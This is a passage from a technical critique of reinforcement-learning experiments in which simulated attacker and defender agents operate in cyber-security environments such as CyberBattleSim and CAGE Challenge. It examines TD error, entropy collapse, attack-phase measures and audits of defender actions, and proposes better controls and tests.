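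| Condition | TD error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No change | falls from 0.013 to 0.001 by batch 3,000, then rises to 0.002–0.003 | levels off at about 470 by episode 5 |
| Random recovery | stays between 0.003 and 0.006 and keeps fluctuating | 60–70% of the no-change level |
| Top action removed twice | rises about sevenfold at the first removal and less at the second, with quick recovery each time | close to the no-change level, with brief dips |

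The rise in TD error shows that the agent's predictions had stopped matching the network. Goel and colleagues also conclude that the policy reorganised in a way that is not visible in the reward. To show this, they would need to compare the attacker's choices in the same situations before and after the removal, because the TD error would also spike if the attacker had merely lost a dispensable action, as ProbeLinux seems to have been.

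The size of the TD error is also a poor measure of how much reward the agent loses. The largest spike accompanied almost no loss of reward. Random recovery reduced the attacker's reward by 30 to 40 percent, but the error rose only to about twice its later no-change level. A developer who ranked these problems by TD error would investigate the less serious one first.

Under random recovery, some of the error is also unavoidable. The attacker can't know which machines the defender is about to restore, so even with a perfect policy it would keep making wrong predictions, as in the example of the action that is rewarded half the time. Goel and colleagues describe the attacker as unable to converge, but it may have learned nearly all it could, and its reward may be lower because the task is harder. Training it for longer, or comparing it with a hand-written attacker facing the same defender, would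 help distinguish between these explanations.

Goel and colleagues label their plotted quantity as both the average TD error and the replay priority, but a priority with an offset of 0.01 can't fall to 0.001. If the plotted numbers are the errors that went into the priorities, the offset dominates them. A transition with an error of 0.013 would be only 1.6 times as likely to be replayed as one with an error of 0.001, although its error is 13 times as large. Individual errors may be far larger than the average, so this doesn't prove that prioritisation was weak, but it is another reason to test the settings before blaming the method.

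Anyone who repeats the experiment should also track the buffer's contents. At the first removal, the buffer still held every experience since the start of training, including all those in which ProbeLinux worked, so the attacker went on learning from experiences that no longer matched the network. Labelling each experience with the time it was recorded would show how much of the error comes from this conflict between old and new evidence.

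### Entropy and logit margin

For PPO agents, the corresponding warning signs come from the action probabilities. Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads them:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Dividing the policy's entropy in a state by the logarithm of the number of actions gives a value from 0, when the policy always picks the same action in that state, to 1, when every action is equally likely. The logit margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. With three actions, the two measures behave as follows.

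| Logits | Probabilities | Normalised entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 50%, 50%, almost 0% | 0.63 | 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 99.98%, 0.01%, less than 0.01% | 0.002 | 9 |

Plotting both the margin and the entropy can help because, as the third row shows, a policy may assign almost no probability to most actions and still give two actions similar probabilities. But a very large margin always forces the entropy towards zero, so a rise in the margin and a simultaneous fall in the entropy count as a single piece of evidence.

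Goel and colleagues tracked both measures while training a PPO attacker in CC500. For the first 18 episodes, entropy was high, the margin was near zero and reward was improving. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy fell almost to zero and the margin rose abruptly. Reward declined only afterwards and didn't recover.

The researchers also recorded the attacker's dominant action in each episode, the one with the highest average across states. It changed often at first. From about episode 18 to episode 27 it was action 6, which they label an SSH connection. At episode 28 it switched to action 11, connect(GIT), which remained dominant until training ended at episode 50. Goel and colleagues call this stage practically irreversible, although they observed it for only 23 episodes.

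Neither low entropy nor a constant dominant action proves that an attacker is repeating itself. A perfect attacker in the chain would crack a password manager whenever it needed a login and connect whenever it had one. Its entropy would always be zero because each state would determine its action. On average, it would use four actions about equally often (a cracking action and a connection for each operating system), and a slight lead could make one of them dominant in every episode.

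Two entropy figures can distinguish this attacker from one that is stuck. The first is the average of the entropies in each state. The second is the entropy of the action probabilities after averaging them over all states. For the perfect attacker, the first figure is zero and the second is about 0.51 on the normalised scale with 15 actions. For an attacker that takes the same action in every state, both are zero. Goel and colleagues don't report the second figure, but the fall in reward makes repetition the more likely explanation in their case, because no single action can carry an attacker along the chain.

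### Did the collapse cause the loss of reward?

Goel and colleagues describe a "consistent causal ordering" in which the policy fails internally before the reward collapses. They give one timeline with exact episode numbers and don't say how many times they trained the attacker. If they trained it only once, their results can't show how often a collapse in entropy leads to a loss of reward, or how often entropy falls just as sharply in runs that turn out well.

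A plausible mechanism is that the attacker tries other actions too rarely to have much chance of finding out that one works better. With the logits in the last row of the table, the two less likely actions together have a probability of about 0.017 percent, so an attacker would try one of them roughly once in 15 episodes of 400 steps. Even if it found a better action, PPO's clipping rule would slow its recovery. If each round can raise a probability by only about 20 percent of its current value, going from 0.01 to 1 percent takes around 25 rounds.

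But something else could have caused both the collapse and the loss. A few oversized updates could make the policy extremely certain and push it towards a bad action. Low entropy would then be a symptom, and raising it might not help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's catalogue of failures in training language models, attributes one type of late collapse to a learning rate that stays constant while entropy falls. Goel and colleagues mention no learning-rate schedule. The timing is weak evidence anyway, because entropy normally falls as an agent learns, so it will have fallen before almost anything that goes wrong late in training.

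Language-model researchers have also deliberately changed the entropy. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two sizes of entropy bonus, an extra term in training that rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. The larger bonus prevented the collapse more effectively and led to better test results. This is evidence that entropy affects performance, at least in that setting. But *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that performance still stalled later when loosening the upper clipping limit had prevented entropy from collapsing. Entropy can also rise so far that random choices obscure the learning signal.

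A similar intervention would be easy to run in CyberBattleSim. The developer could save the attacker at episode 18, just before the collapse, and continue training it several times under each of three conditions: the original settings, a larger entropy bonus, and a lower learning rate. If the larger bonus keeps both entropy and reward up, the collapse probably contributed to the drop in reward. If entropy stays up and reward still falls, the main cause is something else. The runs with the original settings would show whether the collapse happens reliably or was bad luck.

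Delaying a collapse doesn't by itself show that a fix works, because an agent that learns more slowly may also collapse later (*Headroom-Drift Replay*, 2026). Researchers should therefore compare runs when they have reached the same score rather than the same number of steps.

### Conflicting readings of connect(GIT)

The collapse also matters for interpreting the attacker's tactics, because Goel and colleagues describe its final action in three different ways.

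| Part of the paper | How it describes connect(GIT) | What the attack log should contain if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | a low-value action that can inflate reward without advancing the attack | repeated rewards but no new machines or passwords |
| Comparison of Q-learning and PPO | a critical pivoting action in CC500 | captured machines, or access that later captures depend on |
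| Analysis of the PPO collapse | the action on which a failing policy gets stuck | repeated use in unsuitable states, with little or no reward |

An action could fit more than one description. A Git connection might be valuable in CTF, which has a code repository, and worthless in the chains. An attacker might also use it well at first and then overuse it. But the last two descriptions both concern PPO in CC500, and they rest partly on the same evidence. Goel and colleagues use their chart of PPO's average logits to argue that the algorithm arrives at effective tactics, then cite the chart's snapshot of episode 40 to confirm that the policy has collapsed. By their timeline, the attacker had already been locked into one action for 12 episodes.

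The agreement between PPO and deep Q-learning in this network could therefore mean that both failed in a similar way.

In Microsoft's version of the chain, Git connections always fail, and the firewall rules for the ordinary Linux machines don't allow Git traffic. This counts against the pivoting interpretation. It also makes it hard to see how the action could inflate the reward, unless Goel and colleagues changed the network. An attacker that keeps trying an action that always fails would fit the collapse. If the action labels are wrong and action 11 is really an RDP connection, the attacker is repeating a move that it needs on Windows machines but that makes no progress without a new password each time.

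The developer could resolve most of this with the attack log, which should list the machine the attacker used, the target, the password, the reward and whether the connection succeeded for each use of action 11. The developer could also disable the action at episode 28 and let training continue. If captures continue at the same rate or increase, the action was not a critical pivot, but if they stop, the attacker did depend on it, regardless of how the action is labelled.

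### Responding to an alarm

A developer should treat a sudden change in these signals as a reason to inspect the agent rather than as a diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs eventually fail, and entropy falls sharply in 90 percent of the failing runs and 40 percent of the healthy ones. That gives 18 correct alarms and 32 false ones, so stopping every run that triggers an alarm would mostly discard good attackers. These rates are invented. Nobody can calculate the real ones for cyber agents from a single collapse, but recording alarms and outcomes over a few dozen runs in a small network would give a first estimate.

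Requiring a second sign can reduce false alarms. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents to do research on the web. They count a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has stopped improving. They then return to the last version saved before the collapse and continue with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Because they change both settings at once, their results can't show which one helps. Their rule can also delay the warning. In the CC500 run, reward was still improving when entropy collapsed, so the rule would not have flagged the collapse until the improvement stopped.

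Saving a copy of the agent at the first alarm avoids much of this trade-off. Training can continue while the developer runs the copy through fixed test situations like those used to compare action values. If the copy chooses confidently and correctly, the alarm was false. If it picks the same action whether or not it has an unused password, the developer can return to an earlier version before wasting the rest of the run. Numerical thresholds from other fields are not much help. *What Broke & Why* lists a fall in entropy from 0.4 to below 0.05 as an early sign of collapse, but that threshold is for models choosing among a whole vocabulary of word fragments, and the same number means something different for an attacker with 15 actions.

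When TD error triggers the alarm, the developer should break it down by action and keep its sign. A run of negative errors for one action suggests that the action has stopped working, for example because a defender disabled it. Errors that stay large but average zero as training continues are more likely to come from chance or from facts the agent can't observe. More replay won't remove these errors, but adding the missing facts to the observation might.

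An attacker can fail to learn without triggering these warning signs. Its entropy can stay high because it is still choosing at random, and its TD errors can be close to zero because it never reaches a reward. A developer can catch both problems by also recording how many new machines the attacker captures in each episode.

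## Dividing an attack into phases

A count of captured machines can also show how far a single attack has progressed. Goel and colleagues use this count to split attacks into an early and a late phase and compare the attacker's reward in the two. The reward was higher in the late phase in every network. They interpret this as a shift from cautious reconnaissance to confident exploitation, but an attacker that never changed its behaviour could produce the same result.

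### The compromise ratio

The compromise ratio is the share of the network's machines that the attacker controls at time t:

C(t) = machines under the attacker's control at time t / all machines in the network

Goel and colleagues divide an attack into two phases using the ratio of machines the attacker holds to all machines in the network. An attacker that holds three of 12 machines, for example, has a ratio of 0.25. The attack is early while the ratio is below 0.5 and late once it reaches 0.5. They expected an early attacker to probe widely, because it has little information about the network, and a late attacker to go after valuable machines.

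They trained deep Q-learning attackers for 20 episodes of 200 steps in CTF and CC22, 100 episodes of 400 steps in CC100, and 200 episodes of 400 steps in CC500. They also repeated the calculation with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. Each cell below gives the mean cumulative reward in the early phase, then in the late phase.

| Network | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
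| CTF | 146.82 / 223.41 | 185.30 / 215.75 | 203.94 / 216.73 |
| CC22 | 229.63 / 361.87 | 290.47 / 335.43 | 321.48 / 341.92 |
| CC100 | 271.34 / 528.63 | 335.36 / 500.87 | 391.52 / 458.37 |
| CC500 | 321.43 / 649.82 | 385.29 / 610.61 | 448.37 / 564.91 |

The late figure is higher at every threshold, but the gap shrinks as the threshold rises, from about 77 points to 13 in CTF.

PPO attackers also earned more in the late phase in all four networks, with smoother reward curves. Goel and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from the structure of adversarial learning rather than one algorithm. It could equally come from the networks or the way they calculated the figures, since these were the same for both algorithms.

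### Progress in an attack and progress over training

An attacker makes progress within an episode as it captures machines, and over training as its policy improves. The compromise ratio measures only progress within an episode and returns to its starting value at every reset. Goel and colleagues nevertheless interpret the higher rewards in the late phase as a change in strategy "as training advances".

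Pooling episodes from different points in training can create a gap between the phases by itself. Suppose a poorly trained attacker earns 2 points at each of 20 steps and never captures half the network. After more training, it earns 10 points per step for 20 steps and captures half the network after step 10. The early phase then contains 30 steps with an average of 4.7 points, and the late phase contains 10 steps with an average of 10. The attacker earned points at a constant rate within each episode, so the late phase has a higher average only because the poorly trained attacker never reached it.

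Random exploration adds to the problem. In CTF and CC22, the attackers trained for 4,000 steps, too few to complete the usual 5,000-step exploration schedule. If the exploration rate falls linearly, about a quarter of the actions were still random when training ended. Steps with a high compromise ratio probably come mostly from later episodes, when the attacker was acting less randomly. Comparing the two phases within the same episode, using a saved policy with exploration switched off, would remove both effects.

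### Two exploration schedules

Goel and colleagues also compared two exploration schedules, each meant to represent a different kind of intruder. Early exploitation starts with almost no random actions and adds more later, like an intruder looking for quick wins. Standard exploration starts with many random actions and reduces them, like an intruder who maps the network before attacking. Standard exploration earned more reward and discovered machines faster in all four networks, and its advantage was largest in CC100 and CC500. The researchers attribute this to its broad, systematic probing.

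The reported settings suggest a simpler explanation. Under early exploitation, the exploration rate starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.005 per step to 0.9, which takes 180 steps. Under standard exploration, it starts at 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.95 until it reaches 0.01. If that also happens at every step, it takes 88 steps. The shortest episodes in this experiment had 200 steps, so both schedules finished within the first episode.

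For the rest of training, the "early exploitation" attacker chose 90% of its actions at random, while the "standard exploration" attacker chose 1% at random. An attacker that acts almost entirely at random will usually earn less reward, whatever it has learned. The early-exploitation attacker also started with no knowledge to exploit.

Goel and colleagues give formulas that describe yet another version of these schedules, in which the rate is constant at first and then changes linearly. If they updated both rates once per episode, the two CTF attackers would have finished with similar exploration rates, about 15 and 20 percent. A log of the exploration rate would show which schedule they ran. Testing both attackers with exploration switched off would show whether one had learned a better policy.

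### What the reward figures measure

Goel and colleagues describe the figures in their table as mean cumulative reward over the steps in each phase. If cumulative reward is a running total, it will nearly always be higher in the late phase. For example, an attacker that earns 10 points at each of 20 steps has a running total that rises from 10 to 200. The total averages 55 over the first ten steps and 155 over the last ten, although the attacker earns at the same rate throughout.

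However, the reported figures don't quite match a plain running total. In this example, moving the boundary from 30 to 70 percent of the way through the episode would raise the early average from 35 to 75 and the late average from 135 to 175. In the table, the early figures also rise with the threshold, but the late figures fall in CC100 and CC500, and fall then recover slightly in the two smaller networks.

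This pattern would make more sense if each figure were the total reward earned within a phase, because a higher threshold moves some of the reward from the late phase to the early one. But the two figures should then add up to the same episode total at every threshold, and in CTF they add up to 370 at a threshold of 0.3 and 421 at 0.7. Perhaps the late average leaves out attacks that never reached the threshold, so that a higher threshold keeps only the better ones.

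Point totals for each phase would still not show whether the attacker changed tactics. In Microsoft's chain code, an ordinary machine is worth 100 points and the final machine 1,000. In a chain of 12 machines, a perfect attacker would earn 500 points on the way to owning half of them and 1,500 afterwards, before small deductions. Throughout the attack, it would alternate between finding a password and connecting to a machine. The second total is higher because the designers put the most valuable machine at the end.

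### Can an attacker in CC500 reach the late phase?

The CC500 figures have a more basic problem. Capturing a machine takes two moves, so even a flawless attacker can capture only 200 of the 500 machines, or 40 percent, in 400 steps. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the late phase should be empty.

Counting only the 350 exploitable machines raises the highest possible ratio to 200/350, or 0.57. An attacker could cross 0.5 with nearly flawless play, but reaching 0.7 would require 245 captures and therefore 490 steps. Goel and colleagues still report a late-phase figure at 0.7.

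The larger number may be an upper limit rather than a count of machines. Microsoft's benchmark notebook runs a chain of 12 machines with maximum_node_count set to 22, a limit used to set up the agent's inputs. Goel and colleagues give the same two numbers for CC22. If they had divided by 22, the ratio in CC22 could never exceed 12/22, or about 0.55, so their late figure at 0.7 suggests that they divided by something else.

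The size of the rewards is also hard to explain. The reported early and late figures at the 0.5 threshold are 385.29 and 610.61. Capturing 250 machines at Microsoft's value of 100 points each would earn 25,000 points before penalties. Even at 10 points each, the value Goel and colleagues give for a workstation, the total would be 2,500.

The experiment must therefore have differed from the published description. The episodes may have been longer, the network smaller or the rewards rescaled, or captured machines may have carried over from one episode to the next. Until the researchers publish the number of captures per episode, the CC500 figures are not evidence of a late phase in a large network.

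### A random attacker as a control

A random attacker doesn't learn, so any gap between its early and late rewards must come from the network or the calculation. Microsoft ran such an attacker on its toy capture-the-flag network and plotted its cumulative reward, which grew as it infected more machines. The attacker took about 500 steps, many of them failed connections, whereas the best strategy needs about 20. Calculating the gap between early and late rewards from this attacker's log would show how large it is without learning.

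Goel and colleagues had already included random search when they compared algorithms at the start of their study, so this control would have needed little extra work. There is a precedent in the documentation for another simulator, Network Attack Simulator, where *Benchmark Scenarios* reports a uniformly random agent's results, averaged over 100 runs. In the smallest network, the agent needed 108 steps on average to reach the goal, with a standard deviation of 44.

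In a long chain, a random attacker may never capture half the machines, so the developer can restore saved states in which the attacker already owns half of them and record its reward from there. A trained attacker will usually earn more than a random one in both phases, so the developer should compare the size of the gap between early and late rewards for each attacker.

A larger gap for the trained attacker would still not prove that its tactics changed, because its options change as the attack progresses. An attacker with no passwords can't connect to anything. Even if it always follows the rule "connect if you have an unused password, otherwise look for one", its log may shift from searching to connecting as it collects passwords. A developer can test whether the tactics themselves change by comparing similar situations at different compromise ratios. For example, they could compare two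 cases where the attacker has one unused password and one undiscovered neighbour, but owns 10 percent of the network in one and 60 percent in the other. If it makes the same choice in both, the compromise ratio has no effect on its tactics there.

### Finding phases by clustering

Researchers can also look for phases in the attacker's behaviour without fixing a threshold in advance. In *CODEX*, Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023) summarise an episode by clustering short text descriptions of what happens in it. Their program writes descriptions such as "The door is open", and a small language model turns each one into a list of numbers so that a clustering algorithm can group similar descriptions. The program then picks representative descriptions from each group and puts them in time order. They tested the method on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games, and on StarCraft II, a strategy game.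 In one MiniGrid episode, it reduced 145 descriptions to 11, including picking up the key and reaching the goal.

Mathes and colleagues also clustered the agent's internal representation of the game at each step, which comes closer to detecting phases. Without using any descriptions, the clustering algorithm grouped the 24 steps of the same episode into three clusters. The first ended when the agent picked up the key, and the second when the door opened. In StarCraft II, however, the algorithm found no clusters in any episode. The researchers suggest that the game's complexity and the agent's shorter training may explain this. An attack on a large computer network could present the same difficulties.

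The number of clusters also depends on the settings. The researchers lowered the minimum cluster size to five to get three clusters in the MiniGrid episode. In StarCraft II, they added step numbers to the text descriptions, and the algorithm then put identical events from the first and second halves of an episode into different clusters. This separation shows only that the algorithm can use the step numbers. A developer who wants to find phases in an attack should leave time out of the input and then check whether the clusters follow one another in time.

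Goel and colleagues ran what they call a CODEX-style analysis, but they clustered whole episodes, so their analysis describes progress over training. For each episode, they added up the positive and negative attributions, which measure how much each part of an observation contributed to a decision. They found three regimes.

| Regime | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-dominated | low | high |
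| Exploratory probing | low | low |
| Goal-directed exploitation | high | high |

They interpret the regimes as a progression from failure through exploration to confident exploitation. Clusters have no order in time, so this interpretation requires showing which episodes belong to each. The label "goal-directed" may also be an overstatement. In the same comparison, the policy's logits ranged from about −0.75 to 0.5 at episode 10 and from −7 to 7.5 at episode 25. If the attributions explain logits, both totals would grow as the logits did, even if the attacker had become confident about a useless action. The PPO attacker that got stuck on one action in CC500 might therefore also count as goal-directed. Comparing the number of machines captured in each regime would test the label.

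### Host status and change points

A developer can also define stages by what the attacker has achieved on each machine. In CyberBattleSim, a machine can be undiscovered, discovered or owned, and a developer could add a stage for machines whose password the attacker has found. Each action then belongs to the stage of its target. This works for a network of any size and lets an attacker be at different stages on different machines.

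Goel and colleagues print a log from the CTF network that shows the difference. At step 956 of an episode, the attacker owned five machines, and it discovered a new one in each of the next three steps. The compromise ratio is 0.42 if the network has 12 machines and 0.56 if only the nine exploitable ones count, so the same three steps could count as early or late. Judged by machine status, they are clearly discovery. But a machine's status doesn't explain why the attacker chose it, and the attacker can move to a new stage without changing its policy.

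Change-point detection looks for the moment when a series of measurements shifts. Suppose an attacker probes in eight of its first ten steps and two of the next ten. If each probe counts as 1 and any other action as 0, the average over all 20 steps is 0.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 5. Using separate averages for the two halves, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers that sum to 3.2. The algorithm tries every possible boundary and keeps the one that reduces the sum the most. It can then search for more boundaries, usually with a penalty for each so that it doesn't split the series endlessly.

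Some boundary will reduce the sum even in random data, so the developer needs to know how large a reduction occurs by chance. Running the same algorithm on attackers with fixed rules gives a baseline. The method also works on training records, where the developer could measure policy entropy or the share of each action per episode. The experiment in which a defender twice disabled the attacker's best action is a useful test because the timing of both changes is known. A detector should find them, although they are changes to the network, and the attacker's tactics may not have changed in response.

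### The CAGE 4 attacker as an answer key

The scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 allows a stricter test because its rules are public. It keeps a status for every machine it knows about. At each decision it picks a machine, at random by default, and then chooses an action using the probabilities listed in CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview*.

| What the attacker has | Subnet not yet scanned | Subnet scanned |
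|---|---|---|
| Address only | scan subnet 50%, identify services quickly 25% or stealthily 25% | identify services quickly 50% or stealthily 50% |
| List of services | scan subnet 25%, check for decoys 25%, exploit 50% | check for decoys 25%, exploit 75% |
| User access | scan subnet 50%, seek root access 50% | seek root access 100% |
| Root access | scan subnet 50%, disrupt operations 25%, degrade services 25% | disrupt operations 50%, degrade services 50% |

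To test a phase detector, a developer would save the status of the chosen machine at each decision, give the detector only the action log, and compare its answers with the saved statuses. Some actions are easy to place, such as an attempt to gain root access, which always means that the attacker believes it has user access. A subnet scan is harder to place because it can occur at all four levels of access. If the four are equally common among machines in unscanned subnets, the best guess from a scan alone is right only 29 percent of the time. A detector has to use earlier actions to do better, and a developer can calculate the possible improvement from the published probabilities.

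The log needs some preparation. An exploit takes four steps, and according to the CAGE Challenge documentation, the attacker returns a "sleep" action while it waits. A detector that treats those entries as decisions could mistake a slow exploit for a quiet phase. The developer should also save the true state, because the attacker's own record can be out of date after a defender removes the attacker from a machine. The standard evaluation log does not contain the true state, so Rice and colleagues built a recorder that captures it at every step.

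The script can also be used to test whether a detector mistakes progress for a change of strategy. At first the script has few known machines to act on, so it mostly scans and identifies services. As it gains root access to more machines, it disrupts services more often. Its log therefore tends to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, although its probability table is the same at step 500 as at step 1. A detector that reports a new strategy here makes the same mistake as someone who infers one from the compromise ratio. A detector that uses rewards may also react to the three mission phases, which change the defenders' penalties but not the script's table.

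To check that a detector can find a real change, the developer could replace the table halfway through an episode with the one for Wrecker, an attacker from Rice and colleagues that concentrates on disruption. On a machine with root access in an unscanned subnet, Wrecker disrupts or degrades services 95 percent of the time instead of 50. A standard statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would need about 12 such decisions on each side of the switch to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. On a machine with known services in a scanned subnet, the probability of an exploit rises only from 75 to 80 percent, and the same test would need about 1,100 decisions on each side. That is more than a 500-step episode contains, so the developer shouldn't penalize a detector for missing the change there.

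The challenge's software also includes an attacker that chooses machines and actions at random, which can serve as a control. Another attacker follows a fixed list of actions, so the developer can place a phase boundary at an exact step. A detector that passes all these tests could still fail on a learned attacker, because a neural network's policy may not depend on the status of individual machines. If the detector fails them, the developer has good reason not to trust the phases it reports for any attacker.

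## Following events and host states through an episode

Each machine's state can also show whether a defender's actions had any effect. Claypoole and colleagues (2025) used this information to audit two trained defenders from CAGE Challenge 2. The defenders usually evicted intruders quickly, but some of their most important actions changed nothing most of the time. It is unclear whether those actions were mistakes, because the defenders couldn't see the record of machine states that the researchers used to judge them.

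### Recording each machine's state

The CAGE 2 network has too many possible states to tabulate. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, put the number at about 10³⁹, counting the services on each machine and what the attacker knows about them. Claypoole and colleagues therefore split the network's state into the states of the 12 machines exposed to attack, which are all the machines except the defender's own.

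Le and Stadler's model has seven levels of attacker progress on a machine, from not knowing that the machine exists to disrupting its services. Twelve machines with seven levels each have nearly 14 billion combinations, but a table that lists each machine separately needs only 84 entries. The table doesn't show how machines are linked. For example, it omits that root access to one particular enterprise server reveals the operational server.

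Claypoole and colleagues saved the true state just before each of the defender's moves, then paired each action with its target's state before and after. They used these pairs to count infiltrations (the attacker gains access to a machine), clearances (the attacker loses it) and encounters with decoys. This invented log for one server illustrates the method.

| Step | State before | Defender's action | Attacker's action | State after | Event |
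|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no access | decoy elsewhere | exploits this server | user-level access | infiltration |
| 2 | user-level access | Remove elsewhere | scans elsewhere | user-level access | none |
| 3 | user-level access | Remove here | scans elsewhere | no access | clearance, two steps after the infiltration |
| 4 | no access | Remove here | scans elsewhere | no access | ineffective Remove |
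| 5 | no access | decoy elsewhere | exploits this server | user-level access | infiltration |
| 6 | user-level access | Remove here | seeks root access here | root access | cause unclear |

The attacker also acts between one saved state and the next. In step 6, both sides act on the same server. Remove may have failed because it doesn't work against that kind of intrusion, or the attacker's action may have overridden it. The states before and after fit both explanations, so the record doesn't show the cause.

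The simulator's rules should settle such cases, but descriptions of them differ. The Alan Turing Institute's *CybORG++*, a guide to a corrected version of the simulator, lists which action wins when both sides act at once. In that list, an attempt to gain root access beats Remove but loses to Restore. The defender moves first in Le and Stadler's model, so Remove would win. A developer can find out which action wins by restoring the saved state and running the step three times, once with both actions, once with only the defender's, and once with only the attacker's.

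### What two defenders did in CAGE 2

Claypoole and colleagues ran the two defenders for 1,000 episodes in each of nine configurations. The official evaluation also had nine configurations, because each entry faced three scripted attackers at three episode lengths.

The defenders usually cleared an infiltration within one or two steps. That is about as fast as possible, because a defender can detect an exploit only from its next observation.

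Remove was effective much less often. About 56 percent of one defender's actions were Removes, but only 0.26 percent of all its actions were Removes on a machine where the attacker had user-level access. At those rates, a 100-step episode would include about 56 Removes, and only about one episode in four would include a Remove on such a machine. If these percentages cover all nine configurations, some of the waste was unavoidable, because the Sleep attacker leaves no intruder to remove.

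Restore looked wasteful in a different way. About 65 to 70 percent of Restores were on machines where Remove, which carries no penalty, would have been enough. Restore carries a one-point penalty, and in Le and Stadler's model it also wipes the machine's decoys, each of which takes the defender a step to reinstall.

Decoys did better, blocking up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately. According to the Alan Turing Institute, Remove fails against exploits of this kind, so decoys stop many of the intrusions that would otherwise require a Restore. But the 94 percent figure is a share of individual attempts, and Kiely and colleagues describe attackers that keep exploiting fake services. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of getting through, an attacker that tried ten times would succeed at least once 46 percent of the time.

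These counts depend partly on the simulator version. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that the original software confuses one kind of decoy with another and can't remove a third kind from a machine. On some machines, it also fails to show the defender many of the attacker's exploits. It reports every Remove as a success, so a defender that uses those reports has no direct sign that most of its Removes do nothing.

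Like the leading entries in the competition, the two defenders had nearly equal scores but used different strategies. Counting actions by the state of the target machine distinguishes a defender that evicts intruders from one that keeps using Remove on clean machines.

Such comparisons should use the same attacker and episode length, because a defender can behave differently when either changes. In Kiely and colleagues' counts, the leading entry installed relatively more decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing intruders in long ones. The second entry used Restore more often against Meander than against B-line.

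An audit also describes a defender only in the network where it took place. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, tested the leading CAGE 2 entry against B-line over 100 steps. It lost about 14 points on average in the standard network, but 429 when they randomised the layout of the user and enterprise subnets. An audit in the standard network could have shown quick clearances without revealing this weakness.

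### Why an ineffective action may be sensible

An action is a mistake only if the defender had a better choice, given the information it had. Remove carries no penalty, and neither does doing nothing, analysing a machine or installing a decoy. A useless Remove therefore only wastes a step, which matters if a better action was available.

The defender also can't be sure that a machine is clean. The Alan Turing Institute's guide says that the defender's observation shows most kinds of exploit 95 percent of the time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker exploits a particular machine in a given step. If no alarm follows, the probability of a hidden intruder is

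0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.0055

or about 1 in 180. A defender with nothing better to do can use Remove as a free hedge against that possibility, although nearly all of those Removes will count as ineffective. For the defender that Claypoole and colleagues audited, about 1 Remove in 215 was on a machine with user-level access (0.26 divided by 56). The 10 percent is invented, so the similarity between the two figures proves nothing. But a very low success rate is compatible with sensible hedging.

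This behavior could also be an arbitrary habit. Actions that carry no penalty and change nothing all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them, and the defender may have settled on Remove by chance. A developer could test this by rerunning the episodes and replacing Remove with no action whenever the defender chooses it on a machine without an alarm. If the defender's score falls, the Removes were useful as a hedge.

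Using Restore is harder to justify because it loses the defender a point, but Le and Stadler's model shows why a defender might choose it. The same alarm can mean that an exploit gave the attacker user-level access, which Remove can clear, or privileged access, which it can't. The defender can't tell which by analysing the machine until the attacker takes the further step of securing root access.

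Suppose an alarm appears on an enterprise server, and q is the probability that Remove would work. An immediate Restore costs 1 point. Alternatively, the defender can try Remove, analyse the server, and use Restore only if the intruder is still there. This costs nothing if Remove works. If it fails, the intruder stays for two more steps at 1 point each, and the Restore adds a third point. The expected cost is

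3(1 − q)

so trying Remove first is better only if q is above two-thirds. On a user machine, an intruder costs just 0.1 points per step. The expected cost there is 1.2(1 − q), and trying Remove first is better if q is above one-sixth. (The sums leave out the attacker's chance to advance during the delay, which favours Restore, and the loss of decoys, which favours Remove.) A Restore that looks wasteful in the true state may therefore have been a reasonable bet on a server and a poor one on a user machine.

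The rule for simultaneous actions could justify even more of the Restores. B-line normally seeks root access right after an exploit. If that attempt succeeds against a simultaneous Remove but fails against a simultaneous Restore, as the Alan Turing Institute's guide describes, Remove would have failed on many machines where the state before the move suggests it would have worked. Claypoole and colleagues' figure of 65 to 70 percent would then overstate the waste.

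### Scoring actions against what the defender could know

A fairer audit would judge each action by the defender's belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given everything that the defender has done and observed:

b(s) = P(state is s | past actions and observations)

Calculating this exactly would take too long with 10³⁹ states, so Le and Stadler approximate it with a particle filter. The filter keeps a large set of possible states, all consistent with the observations so far. After each of the defender's moves, it picks one of these states at random, runs the same move from there in the simulator, and keeps the resulting state if it produces the observation the defender received. It repeats this until the new set is full.

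Suppose the filter keeps 1,000 states after an alarm on a server, and Remove would work in 700 of them, so the probability q is 0.7. Trying Remove first loses 0.9 points on average and an immediate Restore loses 1, so the Restore was a slightly worse choice. If Remove would work in only 500 states, the Restore was the better choice, even if we later learn that Remove would have worked in the true state.

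Scoring actions by the defender's belief state would separate useful hedges from Removes that had no chance of working. Hammar and colleagues worked out which actions an optimal defender never needs in their model of CAGE 2, including installing a decoy that is already running and taking defensive actions on machines that are uncompromised according to the belief state. For example, a Remove on the operational server in the second step of an episode is not a hedge, because the attacker can't have reached that server yet.

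A policy without memory can't use the whole history, so even this standard may be too demanding. A developer could instead group the log by observation. If the defender received the same observation 1,000 times and Remove would have worked in 300 of those cases, q is 0.3 for that observation. The log must therefore record both what the defender observed and the true state. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a tool that stores both at every step for the defenders it trains.

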